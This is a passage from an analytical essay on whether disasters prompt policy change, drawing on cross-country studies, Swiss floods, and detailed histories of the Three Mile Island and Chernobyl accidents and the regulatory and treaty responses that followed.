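Kahn also found that the House voted on similar proposals before and after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1975 it rejected, by 217 to 176, a proposal to remove the $560 million limit that federal law placed on the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. In July 1987, after both accidents, it voted on raising the limit. Kahn counts 129 members who voted both times. Twenty-five voted for the 1975 proposal and against the 1987 one, and only five did the reverse. (His figures for the members who did not switch, 65 against and 35 in favour, bring the total to 130, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong.) The two proposals were not identical, and much else had changed in twelve years, but the accidents clearly won over few of the members who had voted no.

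The programmes that followed the disasters also differed greatly in size. By 2000 the EPA had spent about $30 billion cleaning up 1,500 waste sites under Superfund. After Bhopal, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes factories report their emissions. The inventory's office received $6.6 million of the EPA's $8.37 billion budget in 2004. Kahn attributes the gap more to the nature of the hazard than to the strength of the shock. The owner of a working factory responds to fines and bad publicity, but an abandoned dump has no such owner, so the government must clean it up itself.

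### Eighty-five countries

A test confined to five famous disasters and one American legislature cannot show what usually happens. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries and uses 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazard events from EM-DAT, an international database of events that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign help.

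The researchers used most of those events, which go back to 1970, only to calculate each country's long-run average. They then asked whether the country had suffered more than that average from 2007 to 2011, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Finally, they asked whether its disaster policy had improved by 2011–15.

The researchers measured policy change using the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan that governments adopted in 2005 to reduce disaster losses. Governments graded their progress from 1 to 5 on 22 goals, in areas such as early warning, public education and emergency preparedness. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but its correlation with the severity of their recent disasters was very weak and slightly negative. This held for every measure of severity, and whether the researchers defined a normal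 year by the past 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. The main exception was that scores in two of the five policy areas, preparedness and the priority given to disaster risk, rose more after costly events, though this depended on how the researchers defined a normal year.

Countries with similar disaster experiences often differed in how much their policies changed. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered economic losses far above their normal level, Japan's partly from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain in the sample, while Japan's did not change.

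Japan's zero also shows a weakness in the scores. In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear safety regulator because of the accident that the tsunami had caused at Fukushima, but the Hyogo goals do not cover nuclear regulation. Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported grades are subjective and that different kinds of officials filled in the forms in different countries. They argue that governments had little reason to inflate the grades because no money or penalty depended on them. Their closer check of the two highest scorers, Swaziland and Chile, could catch exaggeration but could not find reforms that the grades did not cover.

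A disaster could even lower a government's rating of itself. Officials who have just seen their warning system fail may cut its rating from 4 to 2 and then start improving it, and the data would show this as a decline. Nobody knows how often this happened, but it might help explain why several of the correlations are negative.

### Cities and climate policy

Local officials are closer to the damage and to angry voters, so disasters might influence them more. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defences, evacuation routes and maps of urban heat. Forty-seven per cent of the measures dealt with a type of hazard that had struck the city's region in the previous five years.

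That figure probably overstates the influence of disasters, because a city on a flood plain has both more floods and more reason to build flood defences. The researchers initially found that cities in regions with more disasters took more measures against the same hazard, but the relationship disappeared when they allowed for city size, political stability and other national characteristics. Even then, cities in regions with more disasters took fewer measures against other kinds of hazard, which suggests that repeated floods may draw attention away from, say, heatwaves.

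Deaths had no clear influence on any type of measure. Economic losses did, but mainly in countries with stable politics and officials appointed on merit, where larger losses were associated with more measures against the hazard responsible and more general preparedness. Nohrstedt and colleagues suspect that wealth explains this, since rich countries have more property to lose and more capable governments. Of the 229 cities in the most stable countries, 227 were in high-income countries. The researchers also suggest that businesses that lose property may lobby more effectively than the families of the dead.

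The city data are also limited. The cities chose to report their measures to a climate-disclosure organisation, so they were probably more interested in adaptation than most. Only ten were in low-income countries. The data do not include adoption dates, so some measures may be older than the disasters thought to have prompted them. EM-DAT records losses for the whole country, so the researchers had to link them to cities by location.

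Rowan similarly found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters between 1990 and 2018 led to climate policy reforms to cut emissions. According to Research2Reality, a science-news site, he used 11 measures, including climate laws, renewable energy generation and the size of delegations to climate conferences, and allowed for delays of one to three years. He found no change even in things that governments can alter quickly, such as the distribution of climate funding, according to the news report *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022). Three years is a short time to draft and pass a major climate law, though it is long enough to send a larger delegation to a conference.

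Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues (2024), in *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action*, found no shift in political parties' attention to environmental policy after extreme weather either. According to the London School of Economics, they searched 260,000 press releases issued by 68 parties in nine countries between 2010 and 2020, and only Green parties were an exception.

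This does not necessarily contradict Birkland's finding that disasters change the agenda, because the two tests measure different things. Birkland counted testimony about the hazard itself. A flood is direct evidence of bad flood defences and only indirect evidence that a country should burn less coal, so a party can respond to the flood at length without mentioning emissions. Fatal storms and heatwaves are also more common than reactor accidents, so they fit Birkland's condition that the event be rare less well.

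In *Silver Lining to Extreme Weather Events?* (2021), the political scientist Lauri Peterson used cross-country data for 2008 to 2017 and concluded that extreme weather leads only highly functioning democracies to do more about climate change. That resembles the result for cities in stable, well-governed countries. But well-run democracies also tend to be rich, so it is hard to say whether good government or wealth matters.

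### The famous cases

If disasters have so little average effect, people probably believe in their power largely because of how they choose examples. Suppose 100 industries suffer a disaster and 100 similar industries do not, and within five years Congress passes a major safety law for twelve of the first group and ten of the second. The disasters raised the chance of a law by two percentage points. But a historian who starts from the twelve laws will find a disaster, hearings and indignant speeches before every one of them.

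People tend to remember disasters that led to laws, which makes disasters seem more likely to change policy than they are. In 1969 sparks from a passing train set fire to oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, and three years later Congress passed the Clean Water Act. Writers often present the fire as a cause of the act. But the river had caught fire repeatedly since the nineteenth century, and a fire in 1952 did much more damage, yet Congress passed no comparable law after the earlier fires.

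A fairer method is to list all the major events in one field, including those that led to no policy change. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, did this for Switzerland. They identified 13 major floods between 1848 and 2020 and three fundamental changes in the country's approach to flood protection, then looked for links between them. They call a flood a "focusing event" only if it brought about such a change, a much stricter definition than Birkland's, and three of the 13 floods met it.

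| Flood | Deaths | Cantons affected | Damage (million Swiss francs, adjusted) | Did Glaus and colleagues credit it with a fundamental change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 50 | 5 | 1,436 | Yes: national control of river engineering |
| 1876 | No data | 13 | 826 | No |
| 1910 | 27 | 21 | 584 | No |
| 1978 | 9 | 13 | 930 | No |
| 1987 | 8 | 5 | 1,270 | Yes: land-use planning ahead of technical defences |
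| 2005 | 6 | 16 | 2,800 | Yes: combined management of flood and other risks |
| Seven others, 1993–2014 | 0 to 16 each | 2 to 22 each | 735 or less each | No |

The three floods that led to policy change were the three most expensive. As in the study of cities, deaths and the area affected made no consistent difference. Newspapers and parliament gave considerable attention only to the 2005 flood, so the reforms after 1868 and 1987 did not depend on a public outcry. However, the newspaper figures come only from German-language papers.

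Glaus and colleagues put more weight on the groups that already wanted change. Before the 1868 flood, the Swiss Forestry Association had been warning that deforestation made floods worse. By 1987, environmentalists had spent more than a decade arguing for land-use planning and healthier rivers. Like the earthquake engineers in Birkland's hearings, these groups had an explanation ready when disaster struck. But the researchers relied on histories written after the outcomes were known, which probably give more attention to the campaigners who won.

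Three out of 13 may be too high. The 1868 flood is credited with the act that established national control of river engineering, but that act dates from 1877, only one year after another large flood. The move to combined risk management began with a national platform on natural hazards in 1997 and new guidelines in 2001, so the 2005 flood could have strengthened it but did not start it. Of the three floods, only the 1987 flood was followed within five years by the policy change credited to it, the Hydraulic Engineering Act of 1991. Counting only that case would reduce the total to one in 13.

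### What an average of zero can hide

Large databases have the opposite bias to famous cases. EM-DAT includes events such as a landslide that killed ten people, which few politicians outside the district would hear about. Averaging over thousands of such events dilutes the effect of the few that put a government under serious pressure. In most years, most countries have only fairly ordinary bad weather. Early 1990 was an exception, when a series of severe storms hit Europe within 35 days and several countries had disaster counts more than four standard deviations above their historical average.

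Comparisons between countries also miss reforms prompted by disasters abroad. The Bhopal disaster in India helped lead to the Toxics Release Inventory in the United States. In a test that matches each country's policies only with its own disasters, the inventory would appear as a reform with no disaster behind it, which would make the link between disasters and reform look weaker.

Small samples also make rare reforms hard to detect. If one in ten countries with unusually bad disasters responded by raising its Hyogo score by a full point, more than Chile managed, and the other nine did nothing, the average effect would be 0.1 points. Scores in low- and middle-income countries varied so much for other reasons, with a standard deviation of around 0.5, that a comparison between two groups of about 42 countries could not reliably detect an average difference smaller than about 0.2. The 2021 result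 therefore counts against the idea that disasters usually lead to reform, but it does not rule out major reform after one disaster in ten. The friction model predicts this pattern if most disasters strike before enough pressure has built up.

An average effect can also be close to zero because disasters push governments in opposite directions. Rebuilding may use up the money and staff that prevention needs. Ministers who fear blame may defend the existing system instead of examining it, and an industry that expects new rules will lobby harder against them. Kahn's estimates for Love Canal and Chernobyl differ by 42 points, and the average for all five disasters does not describe either one.

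## What did Three Mile Island change that earlier warnings had not?

Within about two years of the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator, the NRC, made large changes to its rules, and the electricity companies made large changes to how they ran their plants. Neither needed a new law, so votes in Congress reflect little of the response. The accident is also a good test of what a disaster adds to evidence, because engineers had described its central fault in writing at least three times in the eighteen months before it.

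### The study of small leaks

The reactor at Three Mile Island kept its cooling water under such high pressure that the water stayed liquid at around 300°C. A tank of water and steam called the pressuriser regulated the pressure, and a relief valve at the top opened when the pressure rose too high. If such a valve fails to close, water can escape through this small leak until the fuel overheats. Engineers call such a leak a small-break loss-of-coolant accident.

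The government had paid for a study of such accidents years earlier. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. His team listed the failures that could start an accident, traced the equipment failures and human errors that might follow, and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. They found that small leaks were much more likely than the sudden rupture of a large pipe and could do the same damage.

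The NRC nevertheless concentrated its licensing reviews on the large rupture, assuming that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive a lesser one. Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), explained the flaw in the NRC's assumption. A large break happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, while a small one develops slowly, and its outcome may depend on whether operators understand what is happening.

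By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). The Kemeny Commission concluded from WASH-1400's figures that the country should have expected an accident like it in that time. If so, the accident gave no reason to think reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated, but it gave officials a reason to act on the study.

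The study's best-known figure was more reassuring. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which implies only a 2 per cent chance in 400 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The group liked the method, however, and complained that the agency's priorities did not reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. It had still made no systematic use of the study in reviewing reactor designs.

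### Davis-Besse and the memos

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, had an accident that started in almost the same way. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost their supply of water. The reactor's water grew hotter, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck open.

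As the pressure then fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam and pushed up the level in the pressuriser. The operators used that level to judge how much water the reactor held, so the gauge showed plenty while the reactor was losing water. They had also learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, or "go solid", because a full tank has no steam to cushion changes in pressure. They therefore mistakenly cut back the emergency pumps. About twenty minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve that blocked the leak. The plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power and came to no serious harm.

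Several people understood what might have happened at full power. Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), wrote in February 1978 that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been left without water. He asked the company to tell its customers to leave the emergency pumps running. His memo went to the department that dealt with customers, where managers worried that the new instruction might make plants go solid. They referred the question to another department, which still had not settled it when the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's memo.

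The NRC had its own warnings. In January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, worked out how the water level could rise while the pressure fell. His analysis reached B&W, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on safety, but none of them passed the warning on to the companies that ran the reactors. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to interest his superiors in how B&W plants behaved in such events. He took his concerns to two of the NRC's five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

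The Kemeny Commission blamed this silence on a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody had the job of settling them and telling the operators. Lobbying is an unlikely explanation, because nobody with authority ever considered Dunn's proposal and rejected it. NRC staff who investigated incidents focused more on equipment failures than on operator errors, and the agency had no systematic way of looking for patterns in plants' reports. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident, and B&W had not told its customers about those failures. The near miss at Davis-Besse also looked like a success because the plant had recovered.

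Acting on these warnings would have taken little effort, though they are easier to pick out in hindsight from the many others that must have reached the same offices. Dunn was asking for a letter to customers, and B&W's engineers could have calculated whether his instruction would make a plant go solid.

### What the accident added

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps came on automatically, but when the operators saw the pressuriser filling, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

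More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. The leak lasted more than two hours because the operators did not realise they needed to close the second valve. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and overheated. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

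Little of this was new to Dunn and Michelson, but the accident did add some technical knowledge. When it licensed the plant, the NRC had agreed that hydrogen from damaged fuel would not become a problem in the containment building for weeks, even after a large pipe break. At Three Mile Island the hydrogen burned or exploded within ten hours. The commission's 1979 report estimated that no more than a few tons of fuel had liquefied. Engineers lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982 and later found that about half the core had melted.

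The following days also showed how badly prepared the authorities were. The plant's emergency planning zone extended only two miles, while NRC officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away. Some of them recommended immediate evacuation after misreading a burst of radiation, and others wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might soon explode. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already written a report on the weakness of local emergency plans. It happened to come out on 30 March, the third day of the crisis.

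The larger change was that the warnings now had a public audience. In *Catastrophe and Control*, Roush (1994) studied five technological disasters, including this one, and argues that each brought out information that had not been public, which citizens then used to press for safer technology and a say in decisions. For example, by July 1979 newspapers were reporting that B&W's analysis of Davis-Besse might have prevented the accident, and an NRC memo records that agency staff had to address how much difference it would have made.

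The accident also gave the owners of other plants a financial motive to improve safety. It did very little measurable harm to health. The Kemeny Commission quoted a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, of whom some 325,000 would die of cancer anyway. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) note in *Averting Catastrophe* that the average resident in that area received less than 1 per cent of a year's normal background radiation. But the commission put the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the company could repair the reactor, which it never did. A utility could now see that a mistake in another company's control room might ruin it, either directly or by turning the public and the regulators against every plant in the country.

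### New rules and old proposals

The Kemeny Commission delivered its report on 30 October 1979, and its chairman and seven other members testified to Congress the next day. Other inquiries had blamed the operators. The commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but thought that poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room had made something like it "eventually inevitable". It took no position on whether the country should keep building reactors. It mainly called for a change of attitude, and warned that technical fixes would achieve little if the same organisations carried them out in the same way.

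The commission also found that people inside and outside the NRC had repeatedly studied and criticised the agency, with little sign of improvement. It therefore recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside. Carter rejected this, the most radical proposal to come out of the accident, and instead gave the NRC's chairman more power in 1980.

The NRC also made many other changes. It stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, and in May 1980 it published an action plan with well over a hundred tasks, some for its own staff and others for the plants. Many of the main measures had origins before the accident.

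| Measure | Position before the accident | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the emergency pumps running | Dunn proposed it in February 1978 | The NRC sent it to B&W plants within about a week |
| NRC inspectors based at the plants | The NRC authorised the programme in 1977 | The NRC extended it to every plant, with more inspectors |
| Emergency planning zones of 10 miles for evacuation and 50 miles for food and water | A joint task force of the NRC and the EPA recommended them in December 1978 | The NRC made them binding in August 1980 |
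| Better control rooms | A study for the industry's own research institute had criticised existing designs in the mid-1970s | The NRC required design reviews and new instruments |
| A technical adviser on each shift, trained in engineering | New | The NRC required one from 1980 |
| An industry body to inspect plants | New | The utilities founded one in December 1979 |

Operator training changed more than the table shows. Before the accident, B&W's training simulator could not reproduce the conditions that the operators faced that morning. To use the emergency procedures, operators also had to work out which accident they were having before they could look up the right instructions. Under the new procedures, they responded to symptoms, such as falling pressure, whatever the cause. Plants had to install an instrument that showed how close the cooling water was to boiling, which the old control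 room had not displayed directly. Over the following years, most plants acquired a simulator that copied their own control room.

The NRC also created an office to look for patterns in plants' operating reports, a task nobody was doing in 1977. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson.

The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant and reports privately to the company's senior managers. It has no legal powers, but utilities press chief executives whose plants do badly, and the industry's insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The secrecy may encourage frankness, but it prevents outsiders from checking how tough the inspections are.

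Congress played a smaller part. In 1980 it passed an authorisation act that told the NRC to require emergency plans for new plants.

### Did the accident stop reactor building?

Many people remember the accident mainly as the end of nuclear construction in the United States. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, quotes a 2006 magazine article that called this the "received wisdom" but said the truth was more complicated. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend the claim in a working paper, arguing that the accident turned the public against nuclear power, halted the growth of the reactor fleet and held back research in nuclear physics. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths.

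Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, which is consistent with Baumgartner and Jones dating the death of the nuclear option to 1974. They ordered more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1974, only about a dozen between 1975 and 1978, and no more until 2008. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They accept that worries about safety turned people against new plants, but stress that the industry already faced serious economic obstacles. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973 and much more slowly afterwards, so utilities had ordered too much capacity. High interest rates especially hurt plants that took ten years to build.

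The same figure implies that 60 per cent of cancellations came after the accident. Utilities cancelled nearly 40 reactors from 1975 to 1978 and nearly 50 from 1979 to 1982. The accident may explain some of that rise, but so may the recessions and very high interest rates of the early 1980s. To attribute the decline to Three Mile Island, Poberejsky and Gex need a convincing estimate of how many reactors utilities would have built without it, and the collapse of orders in 1975 suggests that number is small.

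The reactor fleet kept growing after 1979. The Kemeny Commission counted 72 operating reactors and 92 more with construction permits, and by 1990 about 110 were operating.

The accident most clearly affected plants already under construction. New requirements forced utilities to change designs and rebuild finished work, which added to costs and delays. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s, but the new emergency rules required a credible evacuation plan, and the county government refused to take part in one. Shoreham closed in 1989 without operating commercially. So the accident probably led to the loss of some reactors that the country had already paid for, but it did not cause utilities to stop ordering new ones.

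### What lasted

Forty-seven years after the accident, inspectors still work at every operating plant, the 10-mile and 50-mile zones still apply to large reactors, and INPO continues its inspections. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Walker was the NRC's historian, though he writes that he had complete independence.

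It is more doubtful that attitudes changed. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, used the NRC's own data to argue that the agency had let significant safety problems go unrepaired for years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a period of stricter rules and enforcement that weakened in the 1990s, when a Republican Congress put pressure on the agency. Both come from critics of the industry. However, unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply during the 1980s and 1990s. Better training probably helped, but the plants and their staff were also getting past their early problems.

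Davis-Besse itself is a less partisan test. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in the lid of the plant's reactor and drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. By then the plant had resident inspectors and regular visits from INPO. The reforms had assigned more people to look for such problems, but the NRC could still delay acting on them.

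US policy in 2025–2026 has been moving towards faster licensing. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up the NRC's work, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, lighten its routine oversight of operating plants, and finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. The order could affect many of the requirements that date from the accident. Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor restarted in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, ran until September 2019, 15 years before its licence was due to expire. Its owner has since announced plans to reopen it to supply power to Microsoft.

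### Which hypothesis fits?

The release hypothesis explains the safety rules best. Dunn's instruction passes the strict test, since a specific proposal had gone unanswered for over a year and was issued in much the same form within about a week of the accident. The planning zones fit less well, because the task force had published its recommendation only three months earlier, too recently to say that it had stalled. The resident inspectors fit the evidence hypothesis better, because the NRC had already decided to have them and the accident led it to expand the programme.

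Dunn's proposal had stalled because his colleagues had not got round to answering him. The accident forced them to answer, though in principle a competent system for handling memos could have done the same. Kingdon's account of policy windows does not quite fit this case, because no change in politics was needed.

INPO is the strongest evidence for the event hypothesis. The utilities had no comparable body before 1979. They created one because any company's accident could ruin them all, which was hard to believe until it had nearly happened. The timing also supports the hypothesis, since they founded INPO within nine months of the accident, without waiting for a law. The decline in reactor orders, the effect people most often attribute to the accident, is mostly coincidence.

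## Why did Chernobyl change policy in some countries and not in others?

After Three Mile Island, other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants but treated the accident as an American problem. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and governments there had to respond within days. The affected countries had very different politics. Italian voters turned against nuclear power, Swedish politicians promised early closures and then withdrew the promise, and France went on building reactors.

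### What Soviet designers knew

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, which cooled the fuel with water and used graphite blocks to sustain the chain reaction. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Steam absorbed fewer, so in some conditions boiling sped up the reaction, which made more steam and sped it up further. Engineers call this a positive void effect.

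The control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow or stop it, had a separate fault. Most had a length of graphite attached underneath. When operators lowered a rod from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and briefly sped up the reaction there. In some conditions, the emergency stop could therefore cause a power surge.

Soviet engineers had found both faults years before the accident. The main source for this is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, in which an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised its own 1986 report. INSAG-7 reprints the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg. He had worked as an engineer at Chernobyl and may have been inclined to defend its staff, but the commission relied largely on the designers' own documents.

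In November 1975 a fuel channel burst at the Leningrad plant, in the first RBMK reactor of Chernobyl's size, releasing radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The next May, an expert commission the responsible ministry had set up after the accident called for a faster emergency shutdown system, which suggests that its members blamed the design. In 1977 the chief designer proposed a change to the emergency system, but most of the reactors, including Chernobyl's fourth, never received it. In 1980 the design institute listed conditions that made the reactor unstable, including low power and too few control rods in the core.

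In late 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl measured the rod effect directly. The project's scientific leadership warned that it was extremely dangerous. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and said he would change the design, but he did not. The limits he recommended on raising the rods were never added to the operating instructions. INSAG-7 attributes this to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

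Those conditions arose during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. Engineers should have completed this test before the fourth reactor went into service in December 1983. On the night, the operators could not reach the planned power, so they ran the test at less than a third of it and raised nearly all the rods. They knew they were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but thought the rule was meant to help them spread the power evenly. The equipment that calculated the figure was 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. When they pressed the emergency stop, the rods went down and the power surged. The IAEA's experts thought the rods were probably decisive but accepted that this might never be known for certain. They severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot.

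Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in who knew about the hazard beforehand. Before Three Mile Island, Bert Dunn's warning at Babcock & Wilcox stalled because managers had not settled a technical question. Soviet designers and ministries had the information for up to ten years, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. INSAG-7 describes a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

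Within six weeks of the accident, the authorities announced remedies. They added absorbers to the core, doubled the minimum number of rods to 30 and required operators to keep almost all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The start-up teams had asked in 1983 for a limit on raising the rods, so the last of these measures passes the strict test for the release hypothesis.

### What Moscow told the world

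Soviet officials gave other governments only part of this evidence. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the accident on "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff (Los Angeles Times, 1986). They admitted the void effect but left out the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's experts found the account plausible.

Analysts abroad then tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet data, and some could not get a large enough surge from the void effect alone. They worked out that the rods might have added to the surge, and Soviet experts acknowledged this in 1987. INSAG-7 also withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, no rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at low power. A former Soviet official told Nuclear Engineering International that in 1989 he had told the head of the regulator that evidence contradicted the 1986 account.

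Roush counts Chernobyl among the disasters that forced hidden information into the open. It did reveal that an accident had happened, but much of the other information came out only when the political system changed. Mitchell points out in *Signposts on the road to recovery* that the full losses became clear only after Ukraine and Belarus became independent.

Western governments therefore made their first decisions on an incomplete account. Knowing about the fault in the rods might not have made them more worried about their own plants, because that fault was peculiar to the Soviet design, whereas any country can have careless operators.

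### Two treaties in five months

Workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation on 28 April, two days after the explosion, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Other governments thus had the specific grievance that nobody had warned them.

The IAEA's governing board decided on 21 May to hold a review of the accident, according to the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986), and called a special session of all members for September. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the session adopted two conventions, on early notification of accidents and on assistance. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so on 27 October.

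The Option Space, a newsletter on historical precedents for AI governance, credits this speed to the IAEA. The agency already had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. Without the IAEA, governments would have had to agree on a forum during the Cold War.

Some of the treaties' content also existed before the accident. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on mutual help in a nuclear emergency and on reporting releases that cross borders. Chernobyl led governments to turn this voluntary guidance into law. This largely fits the release hypothesis, except that governments had not already proposed the guidelines as treaties and failed to get them adopted.

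The notification convention requires a state to tell the IAEA and the countries affected if an accident may send radioactive material into another country in amounts that matter for safety. The state must report the accident's time, place and nature, and other data needed to assess it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties.

The convention leaves out a good deal:

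- It gives no figure for how large a release must be, so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement.
- Under Article 3, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, states may report other nuclear accidents but need not. This clause was a way of dealing with nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.
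- It does not cover incidents without such a release. A law-review note, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, recommended amending the convention to include them.
- It sets no safety standards and no penalties.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident addressed the failure that every government could see, Moscow's two-day silence in April 1986, which it would have obliged Moscow to end. It would not have required anyone to report the dangerous test result that engineers recorded at Ignalina in 1983, because a test result is not an accident.

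The assistance convention is looser still, because a state that receives a request for help must answer promptly but may refuse. Neither treaty dealt with compensation, although the law of the time gave injured people and states no way to obtain damages, as the Peace Palace Library's *30 Years after Chernobyl* notes. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the two main treaties on nuclear liability.

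### The slower agreements

The Convention on Nuclear Safety was the first treaty to cover the safety of the plants themselves. The IAEA's members adopted it in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. It requires each country to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power and to review the safety of its plants. Each country must also submit a report that other members question at a meeting every three years, but the convention has no inspectors or penalties.

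The treaty on nuclear plant safety came in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, which is a long time for a policy window to stay open. Governments could easily accept a duty to warn their neighbours, but rules about plants affected their control over their own industries, and many did not want an international body to have that power. By 1994 public attention had also faded. Mitchell counts 252 articles on Chernobyl in leading American newspapers in 1988 and 46 in 1992. Chernobyl was probably the reason for the treaty, but the collapse of the Soviet Union better explains its timing. The collapse probably made the treaty possible by giving Western engineers access to Soviet-built plants and making the plants' condition a matter for negotiation.

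The companies that ran reactors moved faster. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, with members from both sides of the Cold War. They modelled it on INPO, the American industry's inspection body, and teams from one company's plants began visiting another's. The companies had the same motive as the American utilities that founded INPO ten years earlier, except that the accident they feared might now happen in another country. Like INPO, WANO keeps its reviews confidential.

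### Italy and Sweden

In 1986 Italy's three working reactors produced less than 5 per cent of its electricity. The government planned more, but local opposition had held up new sites for years. After Chernobyl, the small Radical Party and environmental groups collected signatures for a referendum, and the Socialists, who were in the governing coalition, turned against nuclear power.

In November 1987, Italians voted on three nuclear questions, which concerned the state's power to choose sites over local objections, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state electricity company's part in nuclear projects abroad. Closing reactors was not on the ballot because Italian referendums can only repeal laws. Between 72 and 81 per cent voted for repeal. The government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general and had closed all the reactors by 1990.

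This is the clearest case for the event hypothesis. Opposition to nuclear power predated the accident, but without Chernobyl the larger parties would have had little reason to change sides in 1986 or 1987. The country also had little to lose by giving up nuclear power.

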